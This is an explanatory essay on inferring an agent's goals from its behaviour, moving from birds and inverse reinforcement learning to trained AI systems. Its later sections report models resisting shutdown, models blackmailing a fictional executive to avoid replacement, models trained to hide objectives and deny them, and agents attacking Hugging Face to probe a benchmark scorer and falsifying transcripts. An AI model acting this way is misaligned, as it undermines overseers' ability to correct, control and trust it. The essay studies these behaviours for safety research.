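The size of c matters even when it is tiny compared with K. If K is a million bits and c is 20, the lengths differ by at most 0.002%, but under the earlier prior, which halves the probability for each extra bit, the odds can reach about a million to one. The theorem limits how strongly such a prior can favour the intended pair over a degenerate one, but it doesn't show that the prior gives them equal probability. One of the NIPS reviewers made a related complaint about the submitted draft, that the constant could be large and the paper should give an upper bound for it.

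The reversed pair may also differ only in notation, since "minimises −R" and "maximises R" can describe the same agent. Control engineers routinely describe a controller as minimising a cost without implying that it works against its own goal. The two descriptions become rival hypotheses only if the reward has a meaning outside the pair, for instance as a measure of what is good for the bird or as something for a helpful machine to maximise. The sign matters to Mindermann and Armstrong because they are concerned with machines that infer what people want and then pursue it. A convention that planners always maximise would remove the reversed pair, but not the habit or the copied reward.

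### Other kinds of simplicity

The copied reward's program is short but runs slowly. To compare two actions, the planner has to calculate the reward of each, and each calculation runs the whole policy again. An observer might therefore penalise running time as well as length. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* argues that this doesn't help. The habit runs about as fast as the policy because it ignores the reward. The copied reward also becomes fast if the planner can read the reward's program, because the planner can then find the policy in that program and run it only once.

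Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't help either, because the habit has the simplest possible reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the habit, and also the copied reward, which has a very simple planner. But the observer could then combine the two, using the habit in some states and the copied reward in the others.

### Is the intended pair less simple?

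So far, the intended pair could still be the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that for people it is not, and they give three arguments.

They begin with how much detail a good account of human planning must contain. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify the size of this bias for every kind of product and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail; an agent with the copied reward, for example, never makes a mistake.

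They also argue that people's judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational choice in some well-known gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the policy doesn't determine the answers to these questions, a pair that does must contain extra information. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour without finding one.

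A natural objection is that similar arguments would count against physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but they could also start from an empty universe and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. That explanation is also degenerate, and it is only slightly longer than the shortest program for the list. Yet physicists still rely on simplicity. The shortest program for the list may well use the true laws, and the shortest program for a person's policy may likewise use the person's real planner and reward. If so, every degenerate pair contains the intended one and is slightly longer.

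This objection is consistent with the theorem but contradicts the conjecture. There is also a weakness in the arguments for the conjecture, because a complicated pair can still be the shortest way to produce a complicated policy. Information about biases makes the intended pair longer only if that information is not already part of what generates the behaviour.

However, the objection doesn't show that the intended pair is the simplest. The process that produces human behaviour may not divide into one part that sets goals and another that pursues them. It may have many parts, and people could disagree about which to call preferences and which to call mistakes. Even if the intended pair is the simplest, the theorem implies that it is at most c bits simpler than the degenerate pairs.

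The NIPS reviewers were divided on this part of the argument. One initially called the draft's assumption about the complexity of biases strong and unjustified, but found the authors' response convincing and raised the paper's score. Another objected that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiment, and added that existing methods perform well even though no one can guarantee that they recover the true reward. Good performance is a fair defence of these methods when a machine only has to copy an expert, but not when it has to tell the expert's goals from the expert's mistakes.

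### Evidence that could break the tie

Other replies deny that the policy is the only evidence. An observer can also study the mechanism that produces the behaviour. In the mink experiments, for example, the animals produced more of the stress hormone cortisol when they lost access to the swimming pool. This counts against the idea that they hated the pool and were bad at avoiding it, but only if cortisol rises when a mink loses something it wants.

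In an online exchange with Armstrong about the same issue, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless one also had a function from brain states to beliefs, preferences and biases. Such a function is an extra assumption, though not an arbitrary one. If a hungry mink's cortisol rises whenever researchers take away its food, they have some reason to interpret a rise the same way when they take away its pool.

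Natural selection can explain why a bird goes where the food is, but it doesn't favour describing the bird as maximising R over describing it as minimising −R. A bird of either kind would behave identically, so it would leave equally many offspring.

People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and they often agree. Shared biology may explain why they do this so well. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that their result applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. One might be that someone who shouts "Ouch!" after touching a stove didn't want to be burned. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore agree with rejecting the premise that the observer should start with no opinion about planners. They hope that a few normative assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

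It is less clear whether normative assumptions can be true or false. *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts two reasons for treating something as an agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" attributes beliefs and goals to a system in order to predict it, so a bad attribution leads to bad predictions. The purpose of the "preference stance" is to find out a system's preferences so that someone can satisfy them. Two attributions could predict behaviour equally well but lead a helper to do opposite things. If two observers disagree about a normative assumption, observing more of the agent's choices will not show which of them is right.

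### Disliking a patch or believing it empty

An agent that plans perfectly can still have false beliefs. Suppose a soft-optimal bird with λ = 1 chooses between a west patch and an east patch, and each visit is a separate choice. It goes west 73% of the time, so going west is worth one unit more to it. All three of these birds would do that:

| Value of a caterpillar | Believed chance of one in the west | Believed chance of one in the east | Extra dislike of the east |
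|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 60% | 10% | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 0 |

The top bird dislikes the east patch, the middle one thinks the patch is nearly empty, and the bottom one cares so much about caterpillars that a small difference in the odds is enough to decide its choice.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how econometricians and machine learning researchers deal with this problem. The rewards, the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about what each action leads to are now all unknown. In the aviary with the nest and the patch, the observer must infer four rewards, four believed transition probabilities and a discount factor, still from only two percentages.

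Econometricians often assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the actual probabilities. The observer can then measure the probabilities and treat them as the agent's beliefs. If both patches really have a caterpillar half the time, an observer who assumes this will conclude that the bird dislikes the east patch, which is true of only one of the three birds. The assumption is more plausible for a bird that has fed in a stable habitat for years than for one that arrived last week or still follows a rule suited to past conditions.

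An experiment can help. The keeper could let the bird see before each choice that both patches contain a caterpillar. The top bird would still go west 73% of the time, while the other two would have no reason to prefer either patch. But this assumes that the bird recognises a caterpillar through the wire and expects to find it there.

### A known reward

If the reward is known, the observer can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis. The state is the score within a game, and the action is the direction of the serve. The server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Given this reward and some restrictions on the form the beliefs can take, the choice of serves reveals how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning.

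For example, if a server almost always serves wide at a certain score, the model implies that the server thinks a wide serve gives the better chance of winning the game. The researcher can compare that belief with the results of actual serves. If the belief is wrong, the server is making a mistake, which the researcher could not have concluded from the choices alone.

The reward is unusually easy to justify here, because the rules define winning and professionals have strong reasons to want it. But a server who is far ahead in a set might avoid a tiring serve to save energy for the next set. The model doesn't include that motive, so the choice would count as evidence of a belief about winning the game.

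### Unknown discount factors

Similarly, a patient bird that puts up with a flight can behave exactly like an impatient one that enjoys it. In the open aviary, the soft-optimal bird tries to leave the nest 57% of the time. If γ = 0.5, the bird may have the presence reward, under which a flight earns 0.1 less than staying at the nest. If γ = 0, the bird cares only about the next minute, and the same 57% means that a flight earns 0.27 more than staying.

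Closing the door reveals part of the answer. The percentage at the nest falls from 57% to 48%, so the bird must care about the future to some extent. But the size of γ remains uncertain. If d is the reward for a minute in the patch minus the reward for a minute at the nest, the percentages in the two environments imply

d = 0.63 + 0.37(1 − γ)/γ.

This gives d = 1.74 if γ = 0.25, d = 1 if γ = 0.5 and d = 0.67 if γ = 0.9. So the earlier result that these two environments identify the bird's reward up to a constant depends on knowing γ.

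A restriction on the rewards can be enough to determine d and γ. The observer can infer from the closed-door percentages that flying earns 0.1 less than staying at the nest and 1.1 less than staying in the patch. If the observer has reason to believe that a flight earns the same from either place, d must be 1, so γ must be 0.5.

Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Abbring and Daljord (2020) that choices can identify the discount factor under rational expectations and certain restrictions on rewards. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that watching experts who plan over different lengths of time can identify both the rewards and the discount factors.

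### Estimating beliefs and costs together

Inverse rational control estimates an agent's beliefs and its reward together. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019) assume that an animal acts optimally according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong. They acknowledge that inferring both the model and the reward is ill-posed in general and becomes possible only if the researcher constrains the problem enough.

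Their example is a task in which an animal moves through a virtual world to catch a "firefly" that is visible only briefly. It gets a reward if it stops close enough to the target. The method works as follows:

- The researchers describe a family of possible tasks using a few parameters, such as how far the agent thinks each action moves it, how noisy it thinks its senses are and what it finds costly.
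- They train a neural network to find a near-optimal policy for every setting of the parameters.
- They adjust the parameters until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. The result includes an estimate of what the agent believed at each moment.

To see how this can separate a belief from a preference, suppose an agent stops two metres short of a firefly ten metres away. It may believe that each one-metre step covers 1.25 metres, so it stops after eight steps. Or it may know how long its steps are, and stop as soon as it is within a two-metre reward zone to save effort. If the firefly is twenty metres away, the agent with the mistaken belief stops four metres short, while the one saving effort still stops two metres short.

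This comparison works because the list of explanations is short. The method assumes that the agent knows the task's basic structure and can be wrong only about its parameters. It also summarises the agent's beliefs with a simple distribution, such as a bell curve around its best guess. Daptardar and colleagues recovered the parameters of simulated agents that met these assumptions, within the error expected from limited data. They point out that fitting the model to a real animal's behaviour doesn't show that the animal meets them too.

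*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Schultheis and colleagues, 2023) tests a related method on a task where a belief can look like a preference. An agent has to reach a target in a room with one light. Its sense of its own position gets noisier in proportion to its distance from the light. It therefore first goes to the light to find out where it is, which an observer might mistake for a preference for the light, and then heads for the target.

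Straub and colleagues' model has one parameter for perceptual noise and another for a liking for light, so it allows for both explanations. They simulated 100 trajectories of an agent that had no liking for light. Using their method, they correctly attributed the detour to poor perception. A maximum-entropy method that didn't model the agent's uncertainty instead produced a liking for that side of the room.

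They also simulated four other tasks: reaching with an arm, navigating to a target, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. When the agents could see only part of the situation, the method's median error ranged from 11% to 41% of a parameter's true value, compared with 93% to 382% for the maximum-entropy method.

These simulations are a favourable test because the researchers generated the behaviour from the same kind of model they then fitted, and each task had only four unknown parameters. Straub and colleagues warn that with many more parameters, different combinations may again explain the same behaviour. They also expect the method to be inaccurate if an agent's beliefs have more than one peak, for example if it thinks the target is either far to the left or far to the right.

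### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Most researchers assume a soft-optimal planner because it allows for mistakes. But it treats mistakes as random, and people often repeat the same one. Suppose someone sets an alarm every night to go running, and switches it off on 99 mornings out of 100. With λ = 1, the soft-optimal formula implies that staying in bed is worth 4.6 units more than running. If the person stays in bed because they give too much weight to the next ten minutes, recording more mornings makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

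One response is to model particular biases by hand, as Evans and colleagues did for impatience and false beliefs in 2015. In 2019, Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn the planner from data. Mindermann and Armstrong describe an early version of this work, in which a flexible planner started out soft-optimal and was then adjusted to fit an agent with systematic biases. This starting point favours planners that are roughly rational over those that minimise reward. Shah and colleagues also considered learning the planner from examples with known rewards, which is close to the logic of the tennis study.

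Researchers have since asked how accurate the assumed planner has to be. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) looks for the exact conditions under which that planner can be wrong and the inferred reward still correct. It also mentions a 2021 study by Freedman, Shah and Dragan of observers who are wrong about the agent's options. For example, an observer who doesn't know that a cat is guarding a third patch may conclude that the bird dislikes that patch.

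The follow-up by Skalse and Abate, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that for a very wide class of assumed planners, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy, the discount factor or the dynamics is enough to remove any guarantee that the inferred reward is accurate. Skalse and Abate therefore expect that guaranteeing reliable inferences in real situations will be very difficult, perhaps prohibitively so.

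Potential shaping shows how a small error can do so much damage. If we give the patch a potential of 200 and shape the presence reward with γ = 0.5, the new reward is 99.9 for flying to the patch, −99 for staying there, −200.1 for flying back and 0 for staying at the nest. This reward fits the bird's behaviour perfectly, because the best policy is still to fly to the patch and stay. But if someone uses the same reward with γ = 0.51, the large potentials no longer quite cancel. The bird then loses an extra 2 for each minute that ends in the patch, so the best policy is to leave the patch and stay at the nest.

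Limiting the size of rewards rules out this example only if the observer knows the scale of the rewards, as with a soft-optimal bird whose λ is known. If the bird always takes the best action, dividing all four rewards by 200 gives small rewards that fit its behaviour just as well and fail in the same way.

An inference can still be roughly right without the guarantee. Suppose the bird is soft-optimal, the observer knows λ, and physiological measurements show that each flight earns −0.1. If the observer then assumes γ = 0.51 instead of 0.5, the inferred rewards are 0.995 for a minute in the patch and 0.005 for a minute at the nest, close to the true values of 1 and 0. Even assuming γ = 0.9 gives 0.84 and 0.16, which still puts the two places in the right order. Measuring the flight reward limits the error here because the observer can no longer choose potentials of 200.

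## What can behaviour reveal about the objective of a trained AI system?

Behaviour can show that a trained AI system isn't pursuing its training reward, and it can rule out other objectives that someone has thought to test. Identifying the objective the system does have is harder. With language models, the clearest successes so far involve objectives that researchers had deliberately trained into the model.

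Developers have advantages over someone watching a bird, because they wrote the training reward, can run the system in any situation they can build, and can inspect its internal workings. But knowing the training reward doesn't show what the system pursues, just as selection for offspring doesn't make a bird pursue offspring. Training adjusts a system until it scores well in the training situations. Two objectives that lead to the same actions in those situations earn the same score, so training on that score can't select between them.

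### Moving the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Collecting the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent would have earned the same reward whether it sought the coin, ran right or headed for the wall.

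The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent that couldn't cope with the new levels would have died or got stuck, so reaching the end showed that this one was still competent. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where a system stays capable in a new situation but appears to optimise a different reward from the one used in training.

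Counting coins can hide the failure, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, that got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of them, while a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time. The extra 3.63 points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. As with the bird and the closed door, the rival objectives have to lead to different behaviour in the new situations, so someone has to think of those objectives first. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an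 agent to reach a yellow line, with a reward that left open whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

Moving the coin also left two possible explanations of the CoinRun agent's behaviour, that it was running right or that it was heading for the wall. To distinguish between them, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time, which favours the explanation that it was running right.

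Evidence from inside the agent suggested a different objective. The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. A researcher who inferred the objective from these estimates would have expected the agent to stop at the wall or return to it.

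### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that some language models interfered with shutdowns that would have stopped them finishing a task. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, summarises Palisade's fuller study of thirteen models. The models had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

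A model might resist shutdown because it values staying on for its own sake, which some people call a survival drive. It might only want to finish the maths, which it couldn't do if it were shut down. Or it might mistake the warning for part of the puzzle. All three explanations predict resistance in the original set-up.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to separate them by changing the instructions, as it describes in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. It ran its own version of the test 1,000 times under each condition with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro:

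| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may come, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown message only after the model has finished the maths | 100% |

The clear statement also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. The team concluded that the models were trying to follow conflicting instructions and that the experiment offered little evidence of a survival drive. Gemini's written reasoning supports this. In 89% of the cases where it failed to comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

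These rates are not directly comparable with Palisade's because DeepMind counted any response as a failure unless the model complied immediately. Its clearest wording also changed two things at once, telling the model how to comply as well as what took precedence.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which did not always work. By Thorstad's figures, an instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that this applied even if it interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%, and telling it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered the rate to 2%. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes Palisade as saying that it lacked "robust explanations" for why models sometimes resist. The DeepMind team tested Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found that they worked less well than the team's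 prompts. It took this as further evidence that behaviour in this test depends heavily on wording.

I think DeepMind's explanation is the better one for this task, but the experiment cannot rule out a weak preference for staying on.

 

Suppose a soft-optimal model with λ = 1 values obeying the instruction at 10 and staying on at 2. It would resist shutdown in about 0.03% of runs, so 1,000 runs would probably include no resistance. The perfect scores show that obedience outweighs any preference for staying on. To measure that preference, we would need to give the model a choice between staying on and shutting down in which the instructions favour neither.

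An unfinished task doesn't explain every case either. In an Anthropic experiment, most models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, even when the researchers gave them no explicit goal and told them the replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the fictional company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up.

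### Finding an objective that someone has hidden

Nobody knows the right answer in the shutdown dispute, but in an auditing game, the group that trains the model does. That group gives the model a hidden objective or behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. *AI Deception* (2025) lists three sources of evidence for such audits: the training data, conversations with the model, and its weights and internal activity.

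In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI auditor attempted the same task and could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internals. It succeeded in 13% of runs, or 42% when the researchers ran many auditors in parallel and pooled their findings. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something readable, were both key to its success. In one run, the auditor used such a tool and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then checked this by chatting with the model. Anthropic had also used this task to develop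 the auditor, so the success rates may be too high.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each model not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and it won if any of its ten final guesses was right. Some of the results were:

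| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers that the auditor starts and the model finishes | 51.6% |
| Changing internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's internals. They work by taking the model out of its usual role, in which it has learned to withhold the hidden information. The honesty tool did harm partly because it often made models report faults they didn't have, and the auditor then followed false leads.

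How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Some models learned it from documents describing it, others from example conversations. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% for models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Tools that read or change a model's internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% in the first group and lowered it by 3.8 points in the second.

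An auditor can also have the right evidence and still miss the answer. One model wrote programs that passed only the tests it had seen. An interpretability tool detected activity related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditors kept asking general coding questions. As in CoinRun, checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of it.

Most of these audits look for a behaviour, and finding one doesn't establish the objective behind it. *AuditBench* includes a model that always flatters the user and another that has a hidden goal of making users attached to it. Flattery is all there is for an auditor to find in the first model, but the second might flatter users only as a way to make them attached.

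### What internal evidence adds

An auditor with an interpretability tool may succeed only because the model's own explanations reveal the answer. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as approving a request only if logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false one, and the rest had no training in explanation. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

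When the models explained their decisions truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave false explanations or none, tools that measure how strongly each input affects the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Several other popular tools gave no reliable benefit, and mostly detected which inputs the model was reading, whether or not those inputs affected its decision.

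Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2),

where I is the information that the tool's output carries about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from its past decisions and explanations. Information here is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If I is 0.005 nats, the gain is at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. If the tool adds no information about the decision, the gain is zero.

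This limit applies to predicting behaviour. Two objectives that predict the same decisions can still involve different internal processes, so internal evidence might distinguish them without improving any prediction. As with cortisol in the mink, a researcher would first have to know which process goes with which objective, and the CoinRun critic shows that guessing is risky.

Other results depend on the task. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained a language model to answer questions about another model's internal activity. On two of three tests of extracting a secret, it matched or beat the best methods that lacked internal access. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models and gave an AI auditor only conversations to work from. The auditor did better on models that more often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning when they acted on it (a correlation of 0.79).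 Conversation therefore works best on models that state their reasons, which a model that conceals its objective may not do.

Planted objectives may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, while an objective that emerged during ordinary training might be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours will help with natural ones.

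### Recovering a language model's reward

Other researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge replies, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is known, researchers can check the reward they infer against it. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) trains a reward model on the toxicity of comments, uses it to train a language model, infers a reward from that language model and compares the two rewards.

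*IR³* (2026) infers the reward from the difference between a model before and after this training. It assumes that

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y))/Z(x),

where π₀ and π are the probabilities of reply y to prompt x before and after training, R is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

R(x, y) = log[ π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) ] + log Z(x).

Suppose every reply to some prompt is either polite or rude, and training raises the share of polite replies from 20% to 60%. The polite reply's probability has tripled and the rude one's has halved, so the polite reply's reward is higher by log 6, or about 1.8.

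Calculating these probabilities for every possible reply is impractical, so *IR³* trains a network to pick out the trained model's reply from among replies by the old model. In the example, if one reply is polite and the other is rude, the polite one comes from the trained model with probability 0.6 × 0.8/(0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 6/7. The odds are 6 to 1, so the network can learn the difference of log 6 without anyone calculating Z(x).

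The equation leaves log Z(x) free, so this procedure determines the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. It recovers the difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt, but not between replies to different prompts. For example, if the known rewards are 2 and 0 for two replies to one prompt and 1 and −1 for two replies to another, a recovered reward of 2 and 0 for the first prompt and 6 and 4 for the second fits the behaviour exactly, even though it ranks the worse reply to the second prompt above the better reply to the first. A fair comparison with the known reward therefore uses replies to the same prompt.

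Even there, the recovered reward matches the training reward only if training reached the optimum. A known difference of 3 between the polite and rude replies should raise the polite share from 20% to 83%. If the developers stopped training at 60%, the method would recover a difference of 1.8 instead. The method measures the change in behaviour, so it would also return a reward for a model that had learned to be polite by copying transcripts, with no reward at all. That recovered reward is the copied reward from earlier, written relative to the old model.

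The recovered reward is more informative if it correctly predicts something beyond the replies used to fit it, such as the effect of training another model on it. *IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can lead to the same policy, so two networks could match on the sampled replies and differ on new ones. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests another check, using psychologists' models of how people infer each other's goals to see how robust a learned reward is to different assumptions about thinking. That would at least test the planner that *IR³* assumes.

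### Inferring the motive for an attack

Investigators sometimes have to infer an aim from a single event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) considers whether the agents were trying to steal the answers or find out how the benchmark's automated scorer worked.

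To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string. Days before the attack, the agents had worked out how to generate these strings, so stolen answers would have helped them little. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the string, and their messages and written reasoning show them looking for ways past that check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding the scorer.

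As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the inference depends on knowing what the agents believed. An observer who knew only their actions and the actual scoring rule could easily have inferred theft.

The conclusion is plausible but not certain. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, but some activity was missing, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Because there was so much material, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation could already generate the answers, which is stronger evidence than any one agent's stated reasons, but it only helps to choose between two aims. Both aims would have been means to a passing score, and some of the roughly 700 agents involved may have had other reasons for joining in.

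### Is there a stable objective to find?

Some behaviour is better explained without an objective. Langosco and colleagues test for this by estimating whether a path through a small grid came from an "agent", which tries to reach some square, or a "device", which follows a fixed rule with no goal. They average the probability of the observed path over all the agents, weighted by a prior, and do the same for the devices. When a simulated system went to the place where its goal used to be, the estimated probability that it was an agent was more than 99.9%. When another system got stuck after starting from a new square, the estimated probability that it was an agent was 7%.

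The result depends on the priors, and the only objectives considered were single squares. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger. No one could list the possible objectives of a language model in this way.

Language models raise a further doubt, because their goals may come from the prompt. In the discussion under *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, one of the researchers distinguished a model that adopts whatever goal its instructions set from one with an intrinsic goal that persists across contexts. On this view, a model that resists shutdown to finish some maths has no lasting interest in staying on. It would have no single objective across all conversations, because its goal would depend on the instructions in each one.

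A critic replied that a model could repeatedly resist shutdown without having a lasting goal. Staying on is useful for almost any task, so the model could rediscover this in every conversation, even if its goal were different each time. Consistent resistance would then be a reason to expect more resistance, but not to infer a single objective behind it.

The researcher answered that if goals come from the prompt, developers can also write limits into it and tell the model that those limits take precedence. The critic doubted that developers could list every harmful shortcut in advance. Another commenter asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would stop the resistance without mentioning shutdown, and guessed not. The reply was that it probably wouldn't, but only because a model in such a strange situation can't tell what the user intends. Since both sides expected the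 same result, that experiment could not have settled their disagreement.
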